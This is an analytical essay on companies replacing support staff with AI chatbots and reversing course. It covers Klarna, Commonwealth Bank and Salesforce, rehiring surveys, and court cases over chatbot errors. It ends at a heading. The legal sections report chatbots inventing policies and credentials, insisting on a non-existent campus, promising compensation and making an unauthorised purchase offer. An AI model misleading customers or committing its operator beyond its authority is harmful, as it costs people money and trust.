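The trade press mostly saw the new hiring as a reversal. EMARKETER called it a "sharp reversal", and Fisher (2025) wrote in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* that the company was "flip-flopping". IBTimes UK went further in the headline of *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI*, describing Klarna as "scrambling to rehire humans after customer backlash".

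That headline connects two largely unrelated things. The 40% is the reduction in Klarna's own staff across all departments since 2022, and Klarna achieved most of it by not replacing people who left. The figure excludes support agents, who were not Klarna employees. In 2025 Klarna set out to recruit people to take over work from suppliers, and it had two at the time of the interview.

Klarna told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first". Apart from hiring freelance support agents, it was still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year, and it had reached about 2,900 by November, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. A spokesperson told CX Dive in May that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of all customer inquiries, the same fraction as at launch. At a conference in London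 in June, Siemiatkowski responded to the headlines by saying that "two things can be true at the same time", Davis (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*. He said Klarna would use AI for "boring jobs" and promise its customers "a human connection", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption*.

Klarna's description of itself is mostly accurate. It did change course publicly. After boasting for more than a year about how few people it needed, it said it had given too much weight to cost. But the change affected the human part of the service. There is no sign that Klarna gave its chatbot fewer conversations, as it probably would have if it believed the chatbot had failed.

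### Later figures

| | February 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share handled by the chatbot | Two-thirds of chats | Two-thirds of inquiries | – |
| Equivalent in full-time agents | 700 | – | 853 |
| Time to resolve | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Under 2 minutes; responses 82% faster | – |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% | Down 25% since launch | – |
| Satisfaction | On par with human agents | Steady since the launch | On par with human agents |
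| Savings | $40 million forecast for 2024 | Cost per transaction down from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years | $60 million saved |
| Service and operations costs, latest quarter | – | $51 million, down from $57 million a year earlier | $50 million, up from $42 million a year earlier |

Some of the May 2025 figures may be repeated from the chatbot's first month, rather than new evidence that it was still performing well. The 82% fall matches the original fall from 11 minutes to two, and the two-thirds and 25% figures had not changed either. Klarna may have measured everything again and found the same results. But if the spokesperson was repeating the old figures, they don't show how the chatbot performed during the period when Siemiatkowski thought quality had suffered.

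Cost per transaction is support spending divided by the number of purchases, so it falls when customers buy more without needing help. The comparison also starts in early 2023, about a year before the chatbot launched.

Klarna listed its shares in New York on 10 September 2025 at $40 each, after pausing its plans in April. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* puts its net proceeds at $169 million, and existing shareholders sold most of the shares on offer. Lower support costs had been a large part of the pitch to investors, according to Fintech Takes. Leggett wondered how far Klarna had managed its reported savings with the listing in mind, but she offered no evidence that the figures were wrong.

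Two months after the listing, Siemiatkowski reported that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents. That is 22% more than at launch, while the number of active customers had grown by 32% in the past year alone. The chatbot could therefore be doing more work because more customers were asking the same sorts of questions, not because it had improved. It is also unclear what period the $60 million covers. If it is the total since launch, the chatbot has been saving less per year than the $40 million Klarna forecast for 2024.

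CX Dive pointed out that service and operations costs had risen 19% over the year despite these savings. But costs rose more slowly than the number of customers, so the increase isn't strong evidence that automation was failing. Costs were also almost the same in the first and third quarters of 2025, so much of the apparent rise comes from unusually low costs in one quarter of 2024.

On the same earnings call, Siemiatkowski cited a net promoter score of 73 for Klarna as a whole (call transcript, Klarna, 2025). Customers who like interest-free payments but have never contacted support can raise that score. He also said that Klarna's staff interview more than 200 customers a week and look at 5,000 interactions in detail, which is more useful evidence. He said they come up with about 75 possible improvements a week and estimate what each would be worth to the company. He did not say how many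 of the interactions were support conversations. If many were, Klarna probably knows much more than it has published about whether it solves customers' problems.

Klarna's short announcement for the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026), lists the value of purchases, revenue, operating income and "transaction margin dollars", which is roughly the revenue left after the direct costs of transactions, including bad loans. "We measure our progress in transaction margin dollars," Siemiatkowski said. By the third quarter Klarna had 122 million active customers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). In November it opened a waiting list for a new AI assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes it as a personal assistant that can find products and buy them for its users.

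## Which other companies reversed course, and how common is it?

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, made a clearer retraction than Klarna. In July 2025 it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs, after an AI "voice bot" had reduced calls. On 21 August it said this had been an error and apologised to the staff. News stories now use the term "AI boomerang" for companies that rehire after replacing people with AI. Surveys show that this happens, but they give only a rough idea of how often in customer service, where AI has not led most departments to cut jobs.

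### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

The voice bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to the union representing the bank's staff. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a system that works out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist. The bot also confirmed callers' identities and told them their balances, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

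In late July the bank announced that it would cut the 45 jobs. They were half of a round of 90 cuts, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*. The round included messaging specialists. The bank's staff in India also do that job, and the union was already fighting the bank over moving work there. The bank told iTnews that the bot made it "easier and faster for customers to get help". It also said it had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail division, so some of the 45 workers might have been able to move into those.

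The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, it complained that the bank had given no evidence for the 2,000 figure and would not explain how it had chosen the jobs. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank backed down after a three-week "review", before a hearing set for 25 August. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

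The bank conceded less than many headlines implied. It told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were therefore "not redundant". It said it should have been more thorough and was reviewing its internal processes. In its statement, the bank did not specify what it had overlooked or mention call volumes, the bot's performance or the service customers received.

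The claim that the bank admitted calls had risen comes from the union and the press rather than the bank. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had conceded the rise. Both accounts are plausible, since a lasting rise in calls is an obvious reason to keep call-centre staff. The union also called the bank's claim about falling calls "an outright lie", but nothing in the bank's statement supports that accusation.

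The bank may also have had political reasons to settle. It announced the reversal the same week as a government roundtable on the economy, where unions were pressing for new rules on AI.

### How calls could rise while the bot was answering them

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bot mainly sorted callers, so it could answer a call and still send the caller to a human. The number of calls it answered would then be a poor measure of how much work it took away from staff.

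*CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the contact centre receives about 50,000 phone calls a day. If it was about as busy in 2025, even the 2,000 calls a week that the bot did take away were less than 1% of the total. Suppose the bank normally gets 300,000 calls a week and demand grows by 3%, to 309,000. If the bot finishes 2,000 of them, staff have to deal with the other 307,000, which is 7,000 more than before. The staff would be right that their workload had grown, and the bank could still truthfully say that the bot saved them 2,000 calls a week, because it is comparing their workload with what it would have been without the bot.

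The union's account of what management admitted suggests that the bank knew calls had gone up but expected the increase to be temporary. If so, the bank misjudged demand, which a company could do even if its bot worked perfectly.

The 2,000 calls also seem too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. Split among 45 people, they come to about nine calls each per working day, and balance checks are quick. But some of the 45 did other work. Kathryn Sullivan, for example, had spent the previous few years on a team writing scripts and procedures for the bank's messaging system, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*.

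The bank could have made a better case for the bot by pointing to time saved on calls that still reached its staff. If the bot saved 30 seconds on each of 50,000 calls a day by confirming who the caller was, it would save about 417 hours a day, the daily work of more than 50 people. But a 3% rise in calls would cancel that out. Reports put the bank's call-centre workforce at between 2,400 and 3,000, so handling 3% more calls would take roughly 72 to 90 more people.

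The bot may have caused some of the extra calls by sending people to the wrong team or cutting them off. A repeat contact rate for callers who had been through the bot would help test this, but neither the bank's statements nor the union's include one. Overtime and team leaders on the phones suggest that callers may have waited longer, but they don't show how much longer or whether the bot was the cause. The case is therefore weak evidence about customer outcomes, though it is good evidence that the bank misjudged how many people it needed.

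CBA withdrew the job cuts but continued to automate. In an early 2026 report on its use of AI, it said that some roles "will change or will no longer be required", according to HRD's *CBA*. In May, chief executive Matt Comyn said that "some work will be done by smaller teams", as quoted in The Star's *Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out* (2026).

By July the bank had moved its phone and messaging services, which handle more than two million conversations a month, to a new platform built with Microsoft. The bank told Tarre that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May were "resolved end to end" within the messaging channel. The article doesn't explain how the bank checked that customers' problems were solved, so the figure could be an excellent result or mostly a containment rate. The new system sends customers to a specialist if their language suggests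 that they are vulnerable, and it passes on what they have already said.

### Salesforce kept its cuts

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, often appears in stories about companies that regret replacing people with AI. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. He credited the company's own AI agent, Agentforce, which had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers by then.

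The talk of regret grew after Holmes and McLaughlin reported doubts among Salesforce's leaders in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. Executives who trust language models less may still want to keep their AI agent and, for instance, give it stricter rules. Salesforce told IT Brief New Zealand that its confidence in the technology had increased. It also said that it "did not lay off 4,000 employees" and had moved support jobs to other parts of the company, mainly sales.

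That correction is about what happened to the workers, and Salesforce does not appear to have reversed course. It has not said that it needs them back in support, and Benioff told investors in May 2026 that the company was "mostly expanding only in one area", which was sales (Fortune, 2026).

Salesforce's deployment is a better example of one that kept its gains. After a year, the AI agent on its help site had held 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of customers' questions, according to Salesforce. Satisfaction was roughly the same as for human agents. If the 63% held all year, about 1.6 million conversations ended with an answer, probably without a wait. What happened to the customers in the other 960,000 or so matters as much for judging the service.

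The company sells the product these figures describe, and it did not explain in its announcement how it decides that a question has been resolved. The satisfaction comparison has the same weakness as Klarna's, because human agents may have had the harder questions.

The staffing figures don't quite match either. In a later account, Salesforce said it had moved "hundreds of support engineers" to other parts of the business and had not replaced some of the people who left. Hundreds of transfers can't account for a drop of 4,000, so either many people left and were not replaced, or Benioff's number was imprecise. Someone counting "AI layoffs" from news stories could record this case as 4,000 or as zero.

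### What the surveys measured

Most of the figures in these stories come from three firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Robert Half finds staff for employers, and Forrester and Gartner sell research and advice to companies deciding how to use technology.

Robert Half's survey comes closest to a count of reversals. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that about 29% of the companies surveyed had rehired for the same roles they had eliminated. Forrester estimated that 55% of employers regretted AI-related layoffs (The Washington Times, 2026). In a Gartner survey of heads of customer service departments, 20% said their organisations had reduced the number of agents because of AI (Gartner, 2026). In Gartner's survey of customers, 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience (Gartner, 2026).

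| Sponsor | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, via TechSpot | 2,000 hiring managers in many fields | Rehired for the same roles they had eliminated | About 29% |
| Forrester, via The Washington Times | Employers in general | Regretted laying off workers for AI-related reasons | 55% |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | Reduced agent headcount due to AI | 20% |
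| Gartner, February and March 2026 | 3,566 consumers and business customers | Willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience | 27% |

The 29% covers every field in the survey. Finance had the highest rate, at 44%, followed by human resources at 35% and technology at 32%. TechSpot puts customer support in a group "close behind" those three, so the rate for support was probably near the average.

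Under the survey's wording, a manager who refilled one job out of 50 could give the same answer as one who refilled all 50. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes the same survey more loosely, as covering people hired to do "the same or similar work". Robert Half earns money when employers hire, which is a reason to check its questions carefully but not to dismiss the answers. In explaining their decisions, 38% of the managers said they had underestimated how much human quality control they would need, and 35% said they were disappointed by the productivity gains.

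Forrester's 55% figure measures regret over layoffs. An employer can regret a layoff because it damaged morale or cost too much in severance pay, yet never rehire anyone. The figure also isn't specific to customer service.

Gartner's 20% is the most useful number here because it comes from the people who run support departments. About 64 of the 321 organisations had cut agents because of AI. Staffing had mostly held steady while departments served more customers, according to National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI*. Many companies may therefore have gained from automation by handling more requests with the same people, and would have no job cuts to reverse. But the 20% could be too low, because a company that saves money by using fewer outsourced agents, as Klarna did, might answer that its own headcount has not changed.

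If 20% of service departments cut agents because of AI, and 29% of those later rehired some, about 6% of all departments did both. This estimate is very rough, because the 29% comes from a different group of employers and is assumed to apply only to those that had made cuts. Even if half of the departments that made cuts later rehired some agents, as some headlines suggest, that would be about 10% of all departments, based on the same 20% figure.

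### Forecasts reported as findings

The "half" comes from two Gartner forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed. Gartner (2025) predicted in June that by 2027, half of the organisations that expected to shrink their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire by 2027 for similar work under different job titles. The first forecast is mostly about planned cuts that never happen, while the second is about companies reversing cuts they have made.

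Gartner published the first forecast with a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to retain human agents. The poll is a weak test of whether companies are backing away from automation, because a company that planned to keep ten of its 1,000 agents could also answer yes.

The headline of ITPro's *Digital first, but not digital only* nevertheless said that "half of enterprises are now backtracking", though the article itself described the forecast correctly. A year later, TechSpot's subheading said that "up to 50%" of companies that had replaced workers were "rehiring or expressing regret". It combined a forecast about rehiring with an estimate of regret and presented both as study findings.

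Gartner's explanation of the second forecast is more cautious than the headlines. Its analyst Kathy Ross said that wider economic conditions had influenced most recent job cuts. If she is right, some of the rehiring will happen because business has picked up, whether or not the AI worked. Nearly 80% of the organisations in the October survey planned to move at least some agents into new roles, and 42% were hiring specialists such as chatbot designers, according to Gartner (2025). Rehiring a former agent to check a chatbot's answers could count as a reversal or as part of the original plan.

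### What customers said

The customer survey comes closer to showing whether people were well served, though it asked about attitudes. Of the 3,566 customers, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help. They were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as a general-purpose chatbot, as the company's own. Many customers evidently don't object to AI itself, but 87% thought that companies using generative AI for customer service must also give access to a human, according to Gartner (2026).

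The 27% figure measures what people say they would do after a negative experience, not how many have had one. People often go back to things they said they would avoid, particularly if the alternative is a long wait on the phone. The figure also doesn't show that chatbots are worse than human agents, because callers may be just as unwilling to try again after dealing with a rude or unhelpful person.

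If customers behave as they say, a chatbot's containment rate could rise because some of them stop using it. Suppose 1,000 customers start with a chatbot, which finishes 800 conversations and passes 200 people with harder problems to a human, for a containment rate of 80%. The next time they need help, the 800 all return to the chatbot, but only 27% of the 200 do, and the other 146 phone instead. The chatbot now gets 854 conversations and again finishes 800, so its containment rate rises to 94% even though it has not become better at solving problems. The company would see that customers had moved to the phone only if it also counted the extra calls.

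### Why press reports can't give a rate

Bussewitz wrote for the Associated Press in October 2026 that it "is hard to know" how common reversals are. One reason is that companies have little to gain by announcing them. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told her that shareholders may have liked the original cuts, so managers reverse them quietly. CBA's reversal became public after a union took the company to a tribunal. A company without a union could have refilled 45 jobs over a few months without anyone outside noticing, and if Gartner is right about the different job titles, even a search of job advertisements might miss it.

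Successes are also missing, because a chatbot that works well for three years is not much of a story after the first announcement. The companies that do keep publicising their results, like Salesforce, tend to be selling something. News reports therefore cover plenty of launches and reversals, but say little about departments that added a chatbot and kept their staff.

The stories also mix different kinds of work. Bussewitz discusses Klarna alongside Ford, whose reversal involved engineers who check the quality of cars, and Information Age adds IBM's human resources department. Neither the Ford nor the IBM case involves customer service. The customer service cases vary widely in size, though each counts as one reversal. CBA, a bank with more than 50,000 employees, reinstated 45 jobs, and Klarna had two of its new freelance agents at work when the headlines appeared.

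The companies that could have reversed course are no easier to count. Employers blame AI for job cuts they might have made anyway, and some in Bussewitz's article made "AI-related" cuts to free up money for AI, when no software had taken over the work. To calculate the rate of reversals, a researcher would have to list companies when they replaced support staff, before the outcome was known, and follow all of them, including the ones that never made the news.

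## Who is responsible when a support chatbot gives a wrong answer?

News reports about job cuts rarely show what a chatbot told a particular customer. Legal disputes reveal more because someone has to produce the conversation and work out what it cost. Only a few rulings exist so far. A Canadian tribunal and a German court each held a company responsible for what its website's chatbot told people about its services. A Chinese court cleared the operator of a general-purpose assistant that had promised a user money.

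### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its support chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip. The correct rule was on the airline's "Bereavement travel" page, which the chatbot's answer linked to.

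Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for the discount. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38, then applied for the discount on 17 November. The emails went on until February, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still did not get the refund.

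The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided the case in writing. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee argued for Air Canada. On 14 February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay.

### What Moffatt had to prove

Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false or misleading information through a lack of reasonable care. The first of its five elements is a duty of care, which Air Canada owed Moffatt because it was selling a service to a consumer. The airline's webpage showed that the chatbot's answer was inaccurate. Rivers also found that the airline had been careless, though he had little evidence beyond the error itself and the lack of a good explanation for it.

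The fourth element was reasonable reliance. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. This was probably the airline's best argument, since the chatbot's wrong answer included a link to the page with that rule. But people follow a link like that to learn more, and they have no reason to suspect that the page contradicts the answer. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

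The last element was loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. That phrase, the most famous in the case, may be his rather than the airline's. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes it to the airline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a news report that does the same. The argument Rivers recorded was in one way more extreme than the phrase suggests, because it would also have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers. He rejected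 it, reasoning that a chatbot is part of the company's website and the company is responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that apply to its tickets, but this defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant text. Rivers did not decide whether such a term could have protected the airline, so another company that submits its terms as evidence might do better on similar facts.

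The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Rivers calculated the damages by subtracting the cost of two bereavement fares, with taxes and charges, from what Moffatt had paid. The amounts he lists actually give C$670.88, because two of his sums are out by C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. Air Canada had to pay roughly what the discount would have cost it if the chatbot had been right, with no penalty for the wrong answer.

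The decision does not bind any court, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. The tribunal also did not establish what kind of chatbot this was, since Air Canada gave it no information about the chatbot. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been scripted. If it was, a person wrote the wrong answer, rather than a language model making it up.

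### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

The technology is clearer in a German case about Aesthetify, a company that offers Botox and other cosmetic treatments. Its website had an AI chatbot that answered questions and offered to book appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot stated that the company's two managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked further questions, it gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Both men are doctors but have no specialist qualification, according to *A chatbot gone astray* by the law firm Härting.

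A week later a consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off and had it changed. The new version had an instruction to answer questions about specialist qualifications neutrally, and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. But the company refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, or to pay the association's costs of €260, and the association sued.

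Aesthetify offered a more developed defence than Air Canada. It argued that the AI worked autonomously and that no human had decided what it would answer. An outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's website texts and FAQs, which did not contain the false claims. Aesthetify also argued that customers knew chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles before booking.

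On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over what it told people. The judges took the quick repair as proof of that control. They saw no evidence that customers generally distrust chatbots, and added that a company that believed they did would be unlikely to have used one to talk to them.

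The association relied on the German law against unfair competition, which covers misleading statements that could affect a customer's decision. It did not have to find a patient who had booked a treatment because of the chatbot, or prove carelessness. The court added, though, that Aesthetify should have foreseen the problem, since people considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know how well qualified the doctor is. It ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay the €260 with interest. Each culpable breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

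DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the two doctors liable, but the judgment is against their company. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judges left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

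### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In 2025 a Chinese man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI assistant about university admissions. It described a campus that does not exist and insisted the campus was real when he objected. It then told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

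The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The judgment is not public, so *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, relies on a notice the court published on 29 December 2025. The court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person and can't make a binding promise. The promise did not bind the operator either, because the operator had not authorised the AI to speak for it or programmed it to offer compensation. The court also thought that Liang could not reasonably have taken the offer as a commitment.

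On the separate question of the invented campus, the court held that AI answers are a service, not a product, so the operator was liable only if it had been at fault. The court found no fault because the operator had warned on the welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the conversation that answers might be wrong, and had used the technical measures common in the industry to make them more accurate. The judges considered it unrealistic to expect an operator to check every answer on every subject, though they would demand more of services in fields such as healthcare or counselling. Liang also failed to show any harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

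### Why the results differ

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Hangzhou assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the wrong answer | The airline's own refund rule | The company's own doctors | A university's campus |
| Legal basis | Negligent misrepresentation | Unfair competition | Fault-based liability, and an alleged promise to pay |
| Did the claimant have to show carelessness? | Yes | No | Yes, for the wrong answer |
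| Did the claimant have to show a loss? | Yes | No | Yes, for the wrong answer |
| Result | C$650.88 in damages | Injunction | Claim dismissed |

Much of the difference comes from the subjects the chatbots were asked about. An airline's staff can check its chatbot's answers against the company's own refund rules before customers see any, and most companies with support chatbots can do the same with their own policies. The operator of a general-purpose assistant, which gets questions about every university in the country, has no comparable set of rules to check against.

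This explanation fits the promise of money less well, because the Hangzhou operator knew its own compensation policy just as Air Canada knew its refund rule. The cases differ in whether a reasonable person would have believed the answer. A partial refund on a form submitted within 90 days is an ordinary offer from an airline, but a reasonable person would not expect a software company to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus. If Air Canada's chatbot had offered Moffatt a million dollars, Rivers would probably have found it unreasonable to rely on that too.

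Moffatt had also lost money and could document it. A customer who reads the same wrong answer, notices the contradiction and books nothing has no claim for damages. Liang might have had a stronger case if he had paid for a trip to the campus. The German association could act on the false statement alone because it was asking for an order to stop.

It is less clear how much a warning would help a company with a support chatbot. The Hangzhou operator benefited from its prominent notices. The judges in Hamm rejected the idea that customers discount what chatbots tell them, but Aesthetify had relied on general knowledge about AI, not on a notice beside the chat window. Rivers did not consider a warning. A company could fairly argue that a clear warning makes it less reasonable for customers to rely on the chatbot, but telling them not to trust its refund information would defeat the purpose of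 a support chatbot.

Operators of general-purpose tools sometimes lose. According to Schneier and Sanders, a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. In October 2026, Schebitz reported in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that the regional court in Aachen had issued a preliminary injunction against false statements about a senior hospital doctor in Google's AI Mode. A false statement about a person can harm them even if the reader doesn't act on it, so the lack of reliance that hurt Liang's case matters much less in such cases.

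### What California's law changes

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (originally bill AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use any other defence, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. For example, they can present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, or argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

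If a clinic like Aesthetify were sued for damages in California, it could not argue that the chatbot had acted on its own. It could still argue that the patient had read the doctors' accurate profiles before booking, so the false answer changed nothing, or try to show that the firm that built the chatbot had set it up badly. The second defence may matter most, because many companies buy their chatbots from a supplier. Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expected courts to place the risk on companies that use AI, particularly in disputes with consumers, but thought cases would be more complicated where one company develops a tool and another uses it. In Hamm, using a contractor did not help Aesthetify, because German law made the company answer for the contractor's work.

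The California law probably changes little for customers with an ordinary complaint. Its main use may be to save them from arguing about machine autonomy in disputes over a few hundred dollars. Customers must still prove every element of their claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the bill would ban, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI worked. Amendments in September 2025 then clarified which defences and evidence remain, according to *AB 316*, a later analysis of the bill.

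### Two disputes that ended without a ruling

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was an AI. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the exchange spread among programmers and that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, but nobody has published the number of cancellations.

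"We have no such policy," the company's cofounder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit. He apologised and later said the company had refunded the developer who complained and now labelled AI replies in its support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The logouts came from a software fault that appeared on slow connections. The false answer gave users a reason to leave or to pay for a second subscription, and it presented a fault the company needed to hear about as policy.

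In the second dispute, Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, the dealership where he had bought it. He texted with "Quinn", whom he took for a person, and received an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. When he asked for C$28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30", according to The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot*. A salesperson then phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was a chatbot and that the car was worth C$20,000 at most. The chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli owed with the amount the dealership would pay. The sales manager blamed the error on a miscommunication by a human employee.

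The dealership reinstated the original offer in June 2026 after the Canadian broadcaster CBC contacted it. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) describes these events accurately. No court was involved, though the headline could suggest a court order. The headline figure is in US dollars.

Giacomelli might have had trouble winning a case like Moffatt's. He had not yet sold the car or, as far as the reports show, spent anything because of the offer, so he would have struggled to prove a loss from relying on it. A better argument would have been that he and the dealership had a contract, because then he would not have had to prove carelessness. But he had made a counteroffer, which normally ends the original offer. A lawyer who spoke to CBC thought it was still reasonable to believe that the two sides had a deal, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to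 complete it. The dispute was over a little more than C$7,000, about 11 times Moffatt's damages.

### Do small awards give companies a reason to measure accuracy?

Schneier and Sanders argue that liability is one of the most important ways to make companies care about accuracy, and they accept that it may make some uses of AI unprofitable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the same general argument, that people take more care to prevent harm when they risk having to pay for it. Liability works this way if the people harmed usually claim compensation. Moffatt spent about three months emailing the airline and then went to a tribunal for a few hundred dollars. Most customers would have given up much earlier.

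The sums are also small compared with the savings from automation. Moffatt's full award was worth about US$600. At Fluss's $3.00 to $6.50 per live call, a company saves that much when a chatbot handles roughly 90 to 200 conversations without a human agent. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year this way and gives 1,000 customers the same wrong advice about refunds. If ten of them win awards like Moffatt's, the company pays about $6,000 after saving at least $300,000, and the other 990 customers bear their own losses.

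Bad publicity probably worries companies more than damages do. BMW Toronto gave up about C$7,000 after a journalist inquired, without waiting for a lawsuit. But journalists choose unusual stories, so they are unlikely to cover a chatbot that misstates a delivery fee by five dollars, even if it misleads many customers.

Consumer associations can test a chatbot themselves and seek an injunction without waiting for someone to lose money, which makes a case like the one in Hamm easier to bring. But Aesthetify could stop its chatbot from repeating one false claim by adding an instruction and a word filter, without finding out how often the chatbot was wrong about anything else, such as prices or side effects.

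The best legal reason to measure accuracy is that the results could help a company defend itself. Rivers applied a test of reasonable care, so an airline that regularly checked its chatbot's answers against its fare rules would have had evidence to offer him. The Hangzhou operator won partly because it could document its precautions. However, DLA Piper suggests that courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took care, and Rivers did need little proof of carelessness. Keeping accuracy records is also risky, because a company that finds its chatbot misstating the refund rules and leaves it running has created evidence against itself.

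Containment figures would not help either side in such a case. Moffatt's chat would have counted as contained, and so would a Cursor user's exchange with Sam if the user had believed the email and bought a second subscription.

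## What do controlled studies find?

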